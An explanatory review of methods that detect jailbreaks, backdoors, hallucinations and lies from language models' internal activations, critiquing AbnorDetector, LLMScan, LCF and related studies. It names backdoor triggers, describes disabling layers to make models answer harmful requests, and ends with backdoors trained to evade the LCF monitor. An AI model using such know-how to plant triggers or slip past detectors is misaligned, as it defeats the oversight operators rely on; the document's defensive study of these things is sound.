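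For backdoors, Lite's average accuracy was nearly perfect on Llama-2 and the 70B model but fell to 87.67% on Llama-3.1-8B and 80.59% on Gemma. Using more layers did not always help. On Gemma, Lite identified one backdoor's trigger with 88% accuracy using a quarter of the layers but 81% using half. Full did not have these problems, so the activations contained the evidence, but the counts lost some of it.

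The hallucination average combines very different results across datasets. Accuracy was above 85% in most settings on HaluEval, SciQ (science questions) and Drowzee (questions generated from sources such as Wikipedia). It was much lower on TruthfulQA, where Full averaged 67.96% and Lite was close to chance. On Llama-2, Lite's accuracy on TruthfulQA ranged from 47% to 55% across five selections of layers. With 200 test examples, guessing would usually give an accuracy in that range.

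The revised paper calls the results highly stable because the variance was close to zero. That variance appears to come from repeated runs on the same test examples, so it suggests only that retraining the classifier makes little difference. It doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary with a new sample of prompts, let alone prompts from another source.

The headline averages fell slightly between the two versions of the paper, from 98.54% to 97.43% for jailbreaks, from 94.73% to 91.96% for backdoors and from 83.42% to 82.69% for hallucinations. The revised version adds SciQ to the hallucination data, so the two hallucination averages are not strictly comparable. It also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of abnormal examples caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

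### Attention parts and MLP parts

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether attention parts or MLP parts were more useful. They ran Lite on Llama-2 with all the attention parts, all the MLP parts, or half of each, so the classifier always received 32 counts. The figures are from the revised version, and the hallucination averages cover TruthfulQA, HaluEval and Drowzee.

| Failure | Attention only | MLP only | Half of each |
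|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 96.33% | 99.07% | 98.93% |
| Hallucination | 79.17% | 79.50% | 81.05% |
| Backdoor | 99.75% | 98.50% | 99.92% |

The AbnorDetector paper concludes that MLP parts contribute more to detection than attention parts, and that combining the two is generally best. The evidence for the first conclusion is thin. The MLP advantage on jailbreaks is about 14 of 500 test prompts, there is almost no difference on hallucinations, and attention did slightly better on backdoors.

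The gap between attention and MLP parts in detecting hallucinations also shrank between versions. In the first version, averaging the same three datasets gives 71.8% for attention and 81.0% for MLP parts. In the revised version, the two differ by a third of a point, which gives little reason to connect the result with the role of MLP parts in retrieving facts.

Lite needs more layers than Full. When the researchers cut Lite from half the layers to a quarter, it lost between 1.3 and 4.4 percentage points on jailbreaks, depending on the model. When they cut Full from a quarter to an eighth, it lost at most 1.3 points and gained slightly on one model. In the first version, Lite with an eighth of the layers caught only 62% of GCG attacks on Llama-2, while Full caught 99%. A classifier with eight counts has few useful inputs left if some of them are uninformative, whereas Full still has tens of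 thousands of numbers.

### What separates the jailbreaks from the normal prompts

High accuracy shows that the classifier found some difference between the two sets of examples, but none of the three test designs shows what that difference was. The alternative explanations below are inferred from how Zhou and colleagues built the tests, and their experiments neither confirm them nor rule them out.

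All the normal prompts in the jailbreak test came from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of ordinary instructions. The attack prompts asked for harmful content and also used a technique to get it, such as a template or a suffix. The test had no control prompts to show whether the classifier was detecting the harmful request or the technique.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of the problem when they attribute the excellent results on LAA to its complex but fixed template, which the classifier can recognise once it has learned the relevant features. Recognising the template would help against someone who pastes it in unchanged, but a text filter could do that too.

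The training and test prompts were different but came from the same five sources. Full's classifier had 800 training examples and, on Llama-2, about 80 times as many features as examples. With that many features, a classifier can fit almost any labels in its training data, including labels that depend on patterns specific to one dataset. If the same patterns appear in the test data, they will raise the test score too.

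*When Benchmarks Lie* proposes a stricter test for this kind of detector. It uses 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. It trains linear probes on activations from 17 of them and tests on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. A probe that has learned only the quirks of its training datasets should do worse on the one left out.

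Zhou and colleagues also tested the jailbreak classifier on two sets of jailbreaks that were not in its training data. According to their abstract, the detector can still catch novel attacks effectively. This is better evidence than the main test that the classifier learned something beyond the formats of four attacks. But the new jailbreaks still ask for harmful things, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier detects harmful content or the way the request is framed. The test also covered only jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the same classifier would notice a backdoor or a hallucination.

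Besides how well the detector catches new attacks, an operator needs to know how often it flags new kinds of harmless prompt, such as questions about crime fiction, requests for role-play or badly formatted text. Other internal detectors in *Beyond AUROC* raised many more false alarms on real users' prompts than on curated instructions. AbnorDetector might do better, but testing it on Alpaca prompts isn't enough to tell.

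GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, averaged 65.8% on the five datasets, or 82.25% without LAA, which it could not detect. This comparison has a related weakness, because AbnorDetector had trained on 100 examples of each attack in the test, while GradSafe kept its original setup. Some of AbnorDetector's lead could therefore come from those examples. A fairer baseline would be a simple text classifier trained on the same 800 prompts, which would show how much the activations add beyond the wording of the prompts.

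### Testing with a trigger the classifier has seen

The backdoor test used two triggers. The BadNets attack puts the word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt, and VPI (virtual prompt injection) puts the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start. Zhou and colleagues used the same prompts to install these backdoors in all four models and then to train AbnorDetector. The test prompts were new but contained the same two triggers.

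A program that searched the prompts for "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI" would presumably score close to 100% on this test without reading any activations. A defender with 800 labelled triggered prompts could find the triggers by checking what the prompts have in common, so the test leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is detecting a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

The labels add another difficulty, because they record whether the trigger is present and not whether the model misbehaved. In tests of backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat by Li and colleagues, whose software Zhou and colleagues used to install their backdoors, triggers did not always work:

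| Intended behaviour | BadNets, trigger present | VPI, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 87.9% | 81.8% |
| Give a slanted opinion | 65.0% | 13.8% |

If a backdoor of the last kind changes the answer on only 14% of triggered prompts, a detector with perfect accuracy on trigger labels also flags the other 86%, where the answer doesn't change. It detects triggers well, which may be what the operator wants, but its accuracy doesn't show that it has found the activity that produces the bad answer. The backdoors in the AbnorDetector test may have succeeded more often.

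To test whether the classifier detects more than the trigger's wording, the researchers could run the same prompts through a clean copy of each model and train a second classifier on those activations. If the second classifier did equally well, the first one's score would not be evidence that it detects anything more. If the second did much worse, the first one's score must depend partly on the altered weights.

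The baseline in this test was ONION, which deletes words that make a prompt look less natural to a small language model. At its strictest setting, it removed 97.6% of the BadNets triggers but only 76.4% of the VPI ones, because the VPI trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", consists of ordinary words. It also deleted 22% of the words in the prompts on average. AbnorDetector leaves the prompt intact and handled both triggers about equally well. However, ONION needs no examples of the trigger, so it can be used against an unknown backdoor, at least if the trigger is a strange word. AbnorDetector would have to generalise from known triggers to new ones, and *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) later found that it mostly failed on a different backdoor in a model that reads images.

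### Answers the model did not write

In the hallucination test, the researchers gave the language model correct and false answers from the datasets instead of having it generate its own. Three of the four datasets also supply a passage with the relevant facts, which the researchers put in the prompt, so a false answer conflicts with text the model has just processed. Zhou and colleagues think this is why the detector did so much better on these datasets than on TruthfulQA, which has no passages. If they are right, the high scores are mainly evidence that AbnorDetector can check an answer against a document. TruthfulQA is closer to the problem of an unaided model getting a fact wrong, and the count-based version did no better than chance on it.

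The wording of the answers could also explain some of the results. *PARALLAX* (2026) examines hallucination benchmarks that supply both correct and false answers, and compares detectors with a baseline that uses only the text of the answers. This baseline had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. AbnorDetector-Full's accuracy follows much the same pattern, at around 98% on HaluEval for Llama-2 and an average of 68% on TruthfulQA.

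The numbers may be close only by coincidence, because AUC and accuracy are different measures and the prompts in *PARALLAX* contain both answers, while AbnorDetector reads one at a time. Even so, AbnorDetector excels on a dataset where the text alone is almost enough to predict the label. *PARALLAX* argues that a detector has to beat the text baseline clearly before anyone can credit its score to the model's internal state. It also warns that a lead of 0.05 AUC may not be enough, because hidden states can carry the same clues as the text.

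Length is one such clue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers generated by models tended to be longer than correct ones, and that simple measures of length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. The false answers in a benchmark could have their own length pattern. This would be easy to check by comparing AbnorDetector with a length-only classifier on the four datasets. On Drowzee, Full classified every test answer correctly on Llama-2, whichever layers it used. This could mean that conflicts with the passage are very easy to detect, or that the false answers share some regular feature.

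Zhou and colleagues compared AbnorDetector only with Lynx, an open language model specialised in detecting hallucinations. Lynx was 92.2% accurate on SciQ, 86.1% on HaluEval and 71.3% on Drowzee. They used Lynx without further training, but trained AbnorDetector on 400 questions from each dataset. AbnorDetector's lead on Drowzee therefore reflects training on similar questions as well as any benefit of reading activations.

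In use, the detector would have to judge answers the model had just written, perhaps without a passage to check them against. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was less accurate on sentences the model had written. To test whether AbnorDetector has the same problem, researchers could collect free-form answers to the questions from each of the four models, label them right or wrong, and run the existing hallucination classifier on them without retraining.

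## Detectors that disturb the model and measure its response

AbnorDetector reads a model's activations without disturbing the model. Other detectors change part of the model or its input, run the model again, and use the size of the resulting change as a feature. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes two earlier backdoor defences that work this way. RAP disturbs the input and compares how robustly the model responds to clean and triggered text. ONION, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, removes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity.

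A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. Disturbing the model can show what it does use, because if changing a component changes the answer, the model must depend on that component, at least for that prompt. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang et al., 2025) found that features with a causal role predicted a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data better than features chosen without regard to cause. The detectors below are cruder. They disturb many tokens or layers and use a classifier to find a pattern in the results.

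### Measuring a causal effect

In the usual notation, do(x = 1) means setting x to 1 from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The average causal effect of x on an outcome y is

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E stands for the average. In a language model, x = 1 could mean that a layer works normally and x = 0 that the model skips it. Skipping is easy because of the residual stream, since the vector simply passes to the next layer unchanged. For a single prompt there is nothing to average, so the effect of layer ℓ is the difference between two runs:

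effect of layer ℓ = z − z₋ℓ

Here z is the model's score for the first token of its answer, and z₋ℓ is the score with layer ℓ skipped.

Suppose a four-layer model answers a question once normally and once after an instruction to lie, and that z is 12 for the normal answer and 10 for the lie.

| Layer skipped | Normal answer: score (effect) | Lie: score (effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (1) | 7 (3) |
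| 2 | 4 (8) | 6 (4) |
| 3 | 11 (1) | 7 (3) |
| 4 | 10 (2) | 8 (2) |

The average effect is 3 in both cases, but the normal answer depends mostly on layer 2, while the lie depends more evenly on all four layers. A classifier that receives all four effects could tell the two apart. Neither pattern is inherently suspicious, so the designer still needs labelled examples to show which pattern goes with which behaviour.

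### LLMScan: replacing tokens and skipping layers

Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSCAN*, disturb both tokens and layers. They replace each token of the prompt with a dash and measure how far the model's attention scores move:

effect of token i = ‖A − A₋ᵢ‖

where A holds the original attention scores and A₋ᵢ the scores after the replacement. To save time, they look at only three attention heads in each of three layers. Prompts differ in length, so they summarise the token effects with five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, range, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). They also skip each layer in turn and record its effect on the first answer token. One small neural network classifies the token statistics and another the layer effects, and the detector averages their log probabilities.

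The researchers trained a separate detector for each of 14 datasets on each of four models, for a total of 56, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. LLMScan is therefore unified only in the same sense as AbnorDetector. The ranges below cover all the datasets and models.

| Failure | Normal examples | Abnormal examples | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Questions | The same questions with an instruction to lie | 0.92–1.00 | 83–100% |
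| Jailbreak | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests turned into jailbreaks | 0.98–1.00 | 95–100% |
| Toxicity | Prompts about a social situation | Similar prompts asking for something toxic | 0.98–1.00 | 94–98% |
| Backdoor | Harmful requests | The same requests with a trigger | 0.93–1.00 | 87–98% |

LLMScan's lie-detection tests use false answers that the prompt asks for, as in "Answer the following question with a lie," rather than hallucinations. A search for "lie", "lying", "false" and "misleading" would find all 16 of the instructions used. The scores show that the detector can recognise a model following an instruction to lie, or perhaps just the instruction, but not whether it would detect a false answer given by mistake.

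Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak test has a better control than AbnorDetector's. The normal examples they print are themselves harmful requests, so the detector has to distinguish jailbreaks by their adversarial framing or unusual text. But the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag harmless requests from ordinary users.

Detectors that only read activations came close to LLMScan's results. TTPD, an earlier lie detector, averaged 91% accuracy across the lie tests, compared with LLMScan's 94%. RepE, another activation reader, averaged 95% on jailbreaks, compared with LLMScan's 98%. LLMScan's lead was larger on Llama-3.1, at about 11 percentage points for lies and 12 for jailbreaks. LLMScan also scored 50 points higher than ONION on backdoors, but the scores aren't comparable because ONION's is the share of attacks that failed after it edited the prompt, not its accuracy at classifying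 prompts.

The extra runs take about 0.04 seconds per token and 0.08 seconds per layer, so scanning a 30-token prompt on a 32-layer model takes nearly 4 seconds. By comparison, Llama-2-7B writes its whole answer in about 3 seconds, and RepE takes 0.05 seconds. Running the detector in parallel with the model would hide some of the delay but would not reduce the computation. Min, Pham and Sun later compared LLMScan's accuracy and overhead with those of their own detector.

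Zhang and colleagues tested only attackers who don't know about the detector. They argue that even an attacker with the model's weights would struggle, because skipping layers produces separate, discrete measurements that gradient-based search cannot easily optimise. This is doubtful because each run with a skipped layer is still an ordinary differentiable computation. An attacker could therefore search for a prompt that keeps all the layer effects normal, though the search would take longer.

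### Shifting the position information

A transformer needs to know the order of its tokens. The original design adds a pattern of waves to each token's vector, with these values at position p:

sin(p / 10000^(2i/d)) and cos(p / 10000^(2i/d))

Here d is the length of the vector and i indexes a pair of entries in it. *Microsaccade Inspired Probing* (Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu, 2025) adds this pattern to the model's usual position information and runs the model a second time. The method is named after microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye movements people make while looking at a fixed point.

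The detector measures how much the probabilities for the next token change and how much each attention head's pattern changes. This gives 673 features for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers with 24 heads each. A small neural network then labels the example as normal or abnormal. The method needs only one extra run, however long the prompt is.

The paper describes the method as free of task-specific supervision, but the neural network learns from labelled normal and abnormal examples. It reports a separate result for each of 11 datasets on each of three models, and does not test one classifier across different types of failure.

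| Failure | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 0.64–1.00 | 52–98% |
| Jailbreak | 1.00 | 92–100% |
| Toxicity | 0.81–0.91 | 64–82% |
| Backdoor | 0.95–1.00 | 90–100% |

The test sets were probably small. Of the 66 accuracy figures for the method and its baseline, 65 are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test examples. Even a detector that gets all 50 right could have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

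As in Azaria and Mitchell's experiments, the researchers supplied the false statements, such as one placing the Acropolis of Athens in Italy. The results varied widely. On science questions, the AUC was 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.64 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

The backdoor result is even harder to interpret, because the models had no backdoors. Melo and colleagues used standard public models without further fine-tuning and gave them texts from backdoor datasets. In one pair, both texts contain the same harmful request, but the "abnormal" one begins with "Discussing OpenAI", which is just an extra phrase to an unmodified model.

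This serves as the clean-model control that the AbnorDetector experiments lacked. It shows that a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.95 or more on this kind of test by responding to the text alone. LLMScan's backdoor scores are in the same range, and two of the three datasets came from Zhang and colleagues' collection. Those scores are therefore weak evidence that LLMScan detects an active backdoor.

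It's also unclear whether position information matters. With random noise instead of the wave pattern, the average AUC was 0.89–0.93, depending on the model and the type of noise, compared with 0.93–0.97 for the waves. The paper concludes that the useful information lies in the position signal. But noise added to a token's vector disturbs its meaning as well as its position, so the detector may just be measuring sensitivity to any disturbance. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the undisturbed attention patterns would show whether the disturbance helps at all.

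Melo and colleagues report that their method usually beats LLMScan, sometimes by a wide margin. But they used only LLMScan's layer features and list no more than three layers per model for this baseline. On one set of jailbreaks, their version of LLMScan was 80% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, while the original paper reports 99%.

### Four levels of intervention in one framework

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), bring together several kinds of causal analysis. They first intervened on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which initially refused all the plain harmful requests in the test. Removing a run of consecutive layers produced harmful answers to 91–93% of the requests, although they counted a success if any of the possible removals worked. Switching off selected neurons succeeded on 47–58%, and pushing the activations towards those of harmless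 prompts succeeded on 93–96%.

They then built detectors for four kinds of failure. Two disturb the model, by replacing tokens or skipping layers, and measure the change in its scores for the first answer token. The "neuron-level" detector collects the scores of linear probes at every layer, without disturbing the model when it checks a prompt. The "representation-level" detector measures how far the activations are from the average activations for harmless prompts and for harmful ones. A fifth detector, left out of the table, compares the activations of neighbouring layers.

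For each kind of failure, a small neural network learns from labelled examples. The figures are F1 scores, and the ranges cover all three models and every dataset.

| Failure | Replacing tokens | Skipping layers | Probe scores | Distances to averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.43–0.88 | 0.71–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Hallucination | 0.64–0.70 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.48–0.60 |
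| Backdoor | 0.56–0.91 | 0.65–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Fairness (toxic text) | 0.60–0.71 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |

The detectors that leave the model undisturbed did best except on hallucinations. They were also much faster, taking 0.07–0.14 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.9–4.4 seconds for those that replace tokens or skip layers. This is the most direct evidence on whether disturbing the model is worthwhile, and it suggests that reading the activations is better for these failures.

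The hallucination scores make the detectors look better than they are. The test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal prompts, so a program that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.67. On Qwen and Llama-3.1, the token detector caught every hallucination prompt but had an F1 of only 0.698, which implies that it also flagged about 87% of the normal prompts.

Some of the figures may be wrong. On Llama-2, the token detector caught 59.6% of the prompts with optimised suffixes and had an F1 of 0.43, but any detector that catches that many would have an F1 of at least 0.46 on a balanced test.

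Combining all the features raised the hallucination F1 to between 0.956 and 0.987. Strangely, most of the improvement came from the two weakest kinds of feature. On Llama-2, the probe scores alone reached 0.526 and the distances alone 0.476, but together they reached 0.995. Two features that are useless alone can be informative together, for instance if a prompt is abnormal only when they disagree. But Zhao, Li and Sun don't show that this happened, or what the combined classifier had learned.

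The jailbreak detectors were also tested on attacks left out of training. The training data came from the suffix attack GCG and from AutoDAN, which writes fluent jailbreaks. The new attacks were AmpleGCG, in which a trained model generates suffixes, and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request. The probe-based detector caught all of the new attacks, with an F1 of at least 0.98. The layer-skipping detector caught 73–94% of the AmpleGCG prompts and 69–90% of the PAIR prompts. Its largest drop was on Llama-3.1, from 96% for GCG to 73% for AmpleGCG.

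The test shows that the detector transfers to new wording, but it had probably seen the underlying requests in training. All four attacks started from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, and the researchers generated 500 prompts with each attack. Each new attack also resembles one of the training attacks, and the normal prompts came from the same source throughout. A detector that recognised harmful content, but not jailbreaks specifically, would also do well on this test.

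### Which parts of the model matter for each failure

LLMScan's token and layer features were useful for different datasets. For toxicity, the layer features alone were 94–98% accurate, while the token features were 61–74% accurate on three of the four models. For jailbreaks with optimised suffixes, the token features were slightly better on every model.

The best feature depends on the particular backdoor attack as well as the kind of failure. The token features were at most 70% accurate on BadNets, which inserts one trigger word, but at least 92% accurate on CTBA, which inserts three. Layer features did better than token features on BadNets but usually no better on CTBA.

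Zhang and colleagues also compared how the effects vary across layers. Truthful answers depended heavily on a few layers. The effects were usually more even for lies, though lies from Llama-3.1 also had sharp peaks. The effects varied more for jailbreaks and toxic answers than for normal answers. The researchers suggest that harmful answers engage more layers, but a few layers with unusually large effects would also increase the variation.

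In the position experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, the attention heads that best separated texts with and without triggers were mostly in layers 21 to 23. That model had no backdoor, so these heads can only have been responding to the difference in the text. Melo and colleagues found such heads concentrated in the middle-to-late layers for jailbreaks and false statements too, so the results don't show that each failure has its own part of the model.

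Zhao, Li and Sun traced refusal in Llama-2-7B mainly to layers 2 to 12. For about 76% of requests, layer 2 was among the layers whose removal led to a harmful answer, while layers after 13 almost never were. Pushing the activations gave a less localised result, producing harmful answers to 67% of requests when applied only in layers 2–8 and 55% when applied only in layers 22–28. The early layers may be mainly responsible for recognising a harmful request, while later ones carry the result forward.

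They also conclude that only 1–2% of neurons matter for safety. They selected neurons whose weight in a linear probe had a z-score above 2.5 or below −2.5. About 1.2% of random values from a normal distribution would pass that test, so the small percentage partly reflects the threshold. Switching off the selected neurons did change the models' behaviour, but switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful control. They did not produce a similar map for hallucinations or backdoors, so the layers involved in refusal can't be compared with those involved in the other two failures.

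### When the detector learns to recognise the dataset

Zhao, Li and Sun took the normal prompts for all four kinds of failure from Alpaca and the hallucination prompts from TruthfulQA. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to distinguish questions about common misconceptions from everyday instructions, which may explain the high combined score.

The labels have a related problem. The researchers treated every TruthfulQA question as a hallucination case because the questions are designed to provoke false answers, so a question the model answered correctly would still count as a hallucination. A better test would use TruthfulQA questions for both classes and label each by whether the model answered it correctly.

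*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much this kind of shortcut could matter across its 18 datasets. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and one using raw activations did so 89% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising any of these eleven is enough to label its prompts correctly.

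A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when it was tested on a dataset left out of training. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165. On one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, so the drop is not limited to datasets with a single label.

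Results on left-out datasets were also hard to predict. A probe trained without InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, detected 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

Not all of the fall is necessarily due to shortcuts, because a new dataset may also contain a new kind of attack. To look for shortcuts directly, the study checks how much each feature's weight in the classifier depends on any one dataset:

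retention of feature j = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight with dataset i left out. If a weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.1, and the feature was probably helping mainly with that dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. With other cutoffs, the share on Llama ranged from 14% to 56%.

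None of the seven remedies the study tested closed the gap. Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama after training barely changed the AUC, because other features carried similar information. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. It improved results by 21 points on one set of attacks but worsened them by 34 on InjecAgent. Information about where a prompt came from seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious.

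*CHORD* (2026) likewise warns that a hallucination detector that transfers on only one type of data may be relying on features of the task. It therefore tests on seven benchmarks, including factual questions, mathematics, code and the use of software tools.

Another remedy is to make the normal and abnormal examples as similar as possible. *HD-NDEs* (2025) does this with pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", though a detector could still learn to associate "doesn't" with falsehood. For its question-answering tests, however, it picks the correct and incorrect answers whose wording differs most, which makes it easier for a detector to rely on wording instead of truth.

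*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) compares more closely matched groups. It trains a model on invented biographies, then asks the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of new people created by changing only their middle names. Both groups have similar names and get the same kind of question, so the detector has to find a sign that a person was not in the training data.

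## A single score for departures from normal processing

A detector trained only on normal examples cannot memorise the quirks of an attack dataset. However, those examples have to cover what ordinary users do.

### Normal reasons and quirky models

Researchers call this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety theory group, proposed it in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model normally predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it would predict the same image if a thief were about to swap the diamond for a good fake. ARC planned to explain how the model reaches its usual prediction, then test whether the same explanation holds in each new case.

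Under this definition, whether a prompt is an anomaly depends on how the model processes it, not on how unusual the prompt itself is. ARC recommended backdoors as a test case because researchers can deliberately install a second mechanism and know which prompts activate it. But ARC had no precise definition of an explanation. As a statistical substitute, many later detectors measure how far a prompt's activations are from those of trusted examples.

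The research group EleutherAI tested this substitute on "quirky" models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the "correct" names, and had to tell the two kinds of prompt apart on hard questions with new names. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well just by checking for "Alice". EleutherAI's *mad research update* gives an average AUC of 0.95 for that version.

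With the longer lists, the best detector that learned only from trusted examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. On Mistral, distance from the trusted average worked slightly better when the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer (0.83) than when they disagreed (0.79). This detector was therefore responding to more than wrong answers, which fits ARC's definition.

On Llama, success depended on the subject. The detectors' average AUC was 0.89–0.97 on arithmetic but only 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. Different ways of scoring activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. What mattered was the distance between the two kinds of prompt in activation space, which Johnston and colleagues measured at each layer as

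separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance of the activations

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for the two lists of names. No detector did well when this value was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

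### How LCF computes its score

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), the general detector that Min and colleagues published in April 2026, applies the same idea to the changes between layers. It reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It starts by subtracting each layer's activation from the next layer's:

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

The difference between the activations before and after a layer is what that layer adds to the residual stream. Min and colleagues expect activations to change smoothly from layer to layer on normal prompts, and to jump when a trigger or an attack redirects the model.

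LCF then measures how unusual each contribution is, compared with 200 normal examples:

sₗ = √( Σⱼ [(δₗⱼ − μₗⱼ) / σₗⱼ]² )

Here μₗⱼ and σₗⱼ are the average and standard deviation of the j-th number in the contribution over the normal examples. Dividing by σₗⱼ gives more weight to numbers that barely change on normal prompts. Suppose a contribution has only two numbers, with averages of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A prompt that produces 3 and 1.5 gets a score of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. The second number is half as far from its average as the first but accounts for nearly all of the score.

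Some layers have larger scores than others, so LCF puts them on a common scale:

zₗ = (sₗ − s̄ₗ) / σ̂ₗ

where s̄ₗ and σ̂ₗ are the average and standard deviation of that layer's score over the normal examples. Each prompt now has a profile with one number per layer. The final score is the distance between this profile and the average normal profile z̄:

D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) )

P is the inverse of a matrix that describes how the layers' scores vary together. An estimate of that matrix from 200 examples is unreliable, so LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

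P gives the most weight to combinations that normal prompts rarely produce. Suppose the scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.9 on normal prompts. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, D is about 8.9, because the two normally rise and fall together. D can also rise when a layer's contribution is unusually close to the average, so a high score doesn't always mean the activations jumped.

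LCF raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold meant to flag 10% of normal prompts. The 200 examples used to define normal would look too normal if scored against themselves, so LCF leaves out each one in turn, recomputes the last step from the other 199, and scores the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of those scores. The whole calculation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

The actual false-positive rates were usually higher than 10%. They averaged 12.5–15.7% per model in the backdoor tests and were 13–22% for jailbreaks and 13–19% for prompt injections. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. But random error from a small set should also have produced many rates below 10%, and only 2 of the 56 backdoor tests had one. Another possible cause is that each example is left out only in the last step. It still contributes to the averages in the earlier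 steps, which would make the threshold slightly too low.

### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues installed 14 backdoors in each of four models. Half made the model reply "You are stupid!" and half made it refuse. The triggers were the word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the line "Current year: 2024", a particular sentence structure, an archaic style, a combination of several triggers, and one trigger picked at random from several. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the attacker's output with LCF running.

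| Model | All 14 backdoors | Without the excluded case | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | none excluded | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | none excluded | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

Both excluded cases combine the randomly picked trigger with the insulting reply. The attack still succeeded on 77% of triggered prompts for Llama-3 and 77.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues excluded these models as corrupted because they behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts produced similar activations. Excluding them is reasonable, since a model that insults users at random would fail ordinary testing. But an operator who calibrated LCF on such a model without reading its answers would get little protection and no warning that the detector was ineffective.

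The excluded cases also suggest what LCF detects. The random-trigger backdoor uses words such as "BadMagic". When "BadMagic" was the only trigger for the insult on Llama-3, LCF caught every triggered prompt. If LCF reacted only to odd words, it should have caught most of the random-trigger prompts too. The score therefore seems to depend on how the altered model processes the trigger. Running the same prompts through unmodified copies of the models would test this.

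In 49 of the 56 tests, LCF reduced the attack's success to 5% or less. The worst result outside the excluded cases was on Llama-3, where 30% of attacks with the combined trigger still caused a refusal. A simpler version of LCF that read only the third-from-last layer let through 0.5% of those attacks, so combining all the layers can dilute a strong signal from a few layers. But the simpler version did poorly on Qwen2.5-7B, where it let through 14.2% of attacks on average, and 70% for one backdoor that LCF blocked completely.

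CleanGen, an earlier defence, compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a trusted model. With CleanGen, 1.3% of attacks succeeded on Llama-3, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2. It needs a clean second model and twice the memory, but only about 2–4% of answers to normal prompts were incoherent. LCF leaves the answers it allows unchanged, but blocks more than 12% of normal prompts.

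Min and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade LCF. They added a penalty to the training loss on triggered prompts:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · average D

A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to keep its score low. The table shows how often three insult backdoors in Llama-3 still succeeded.

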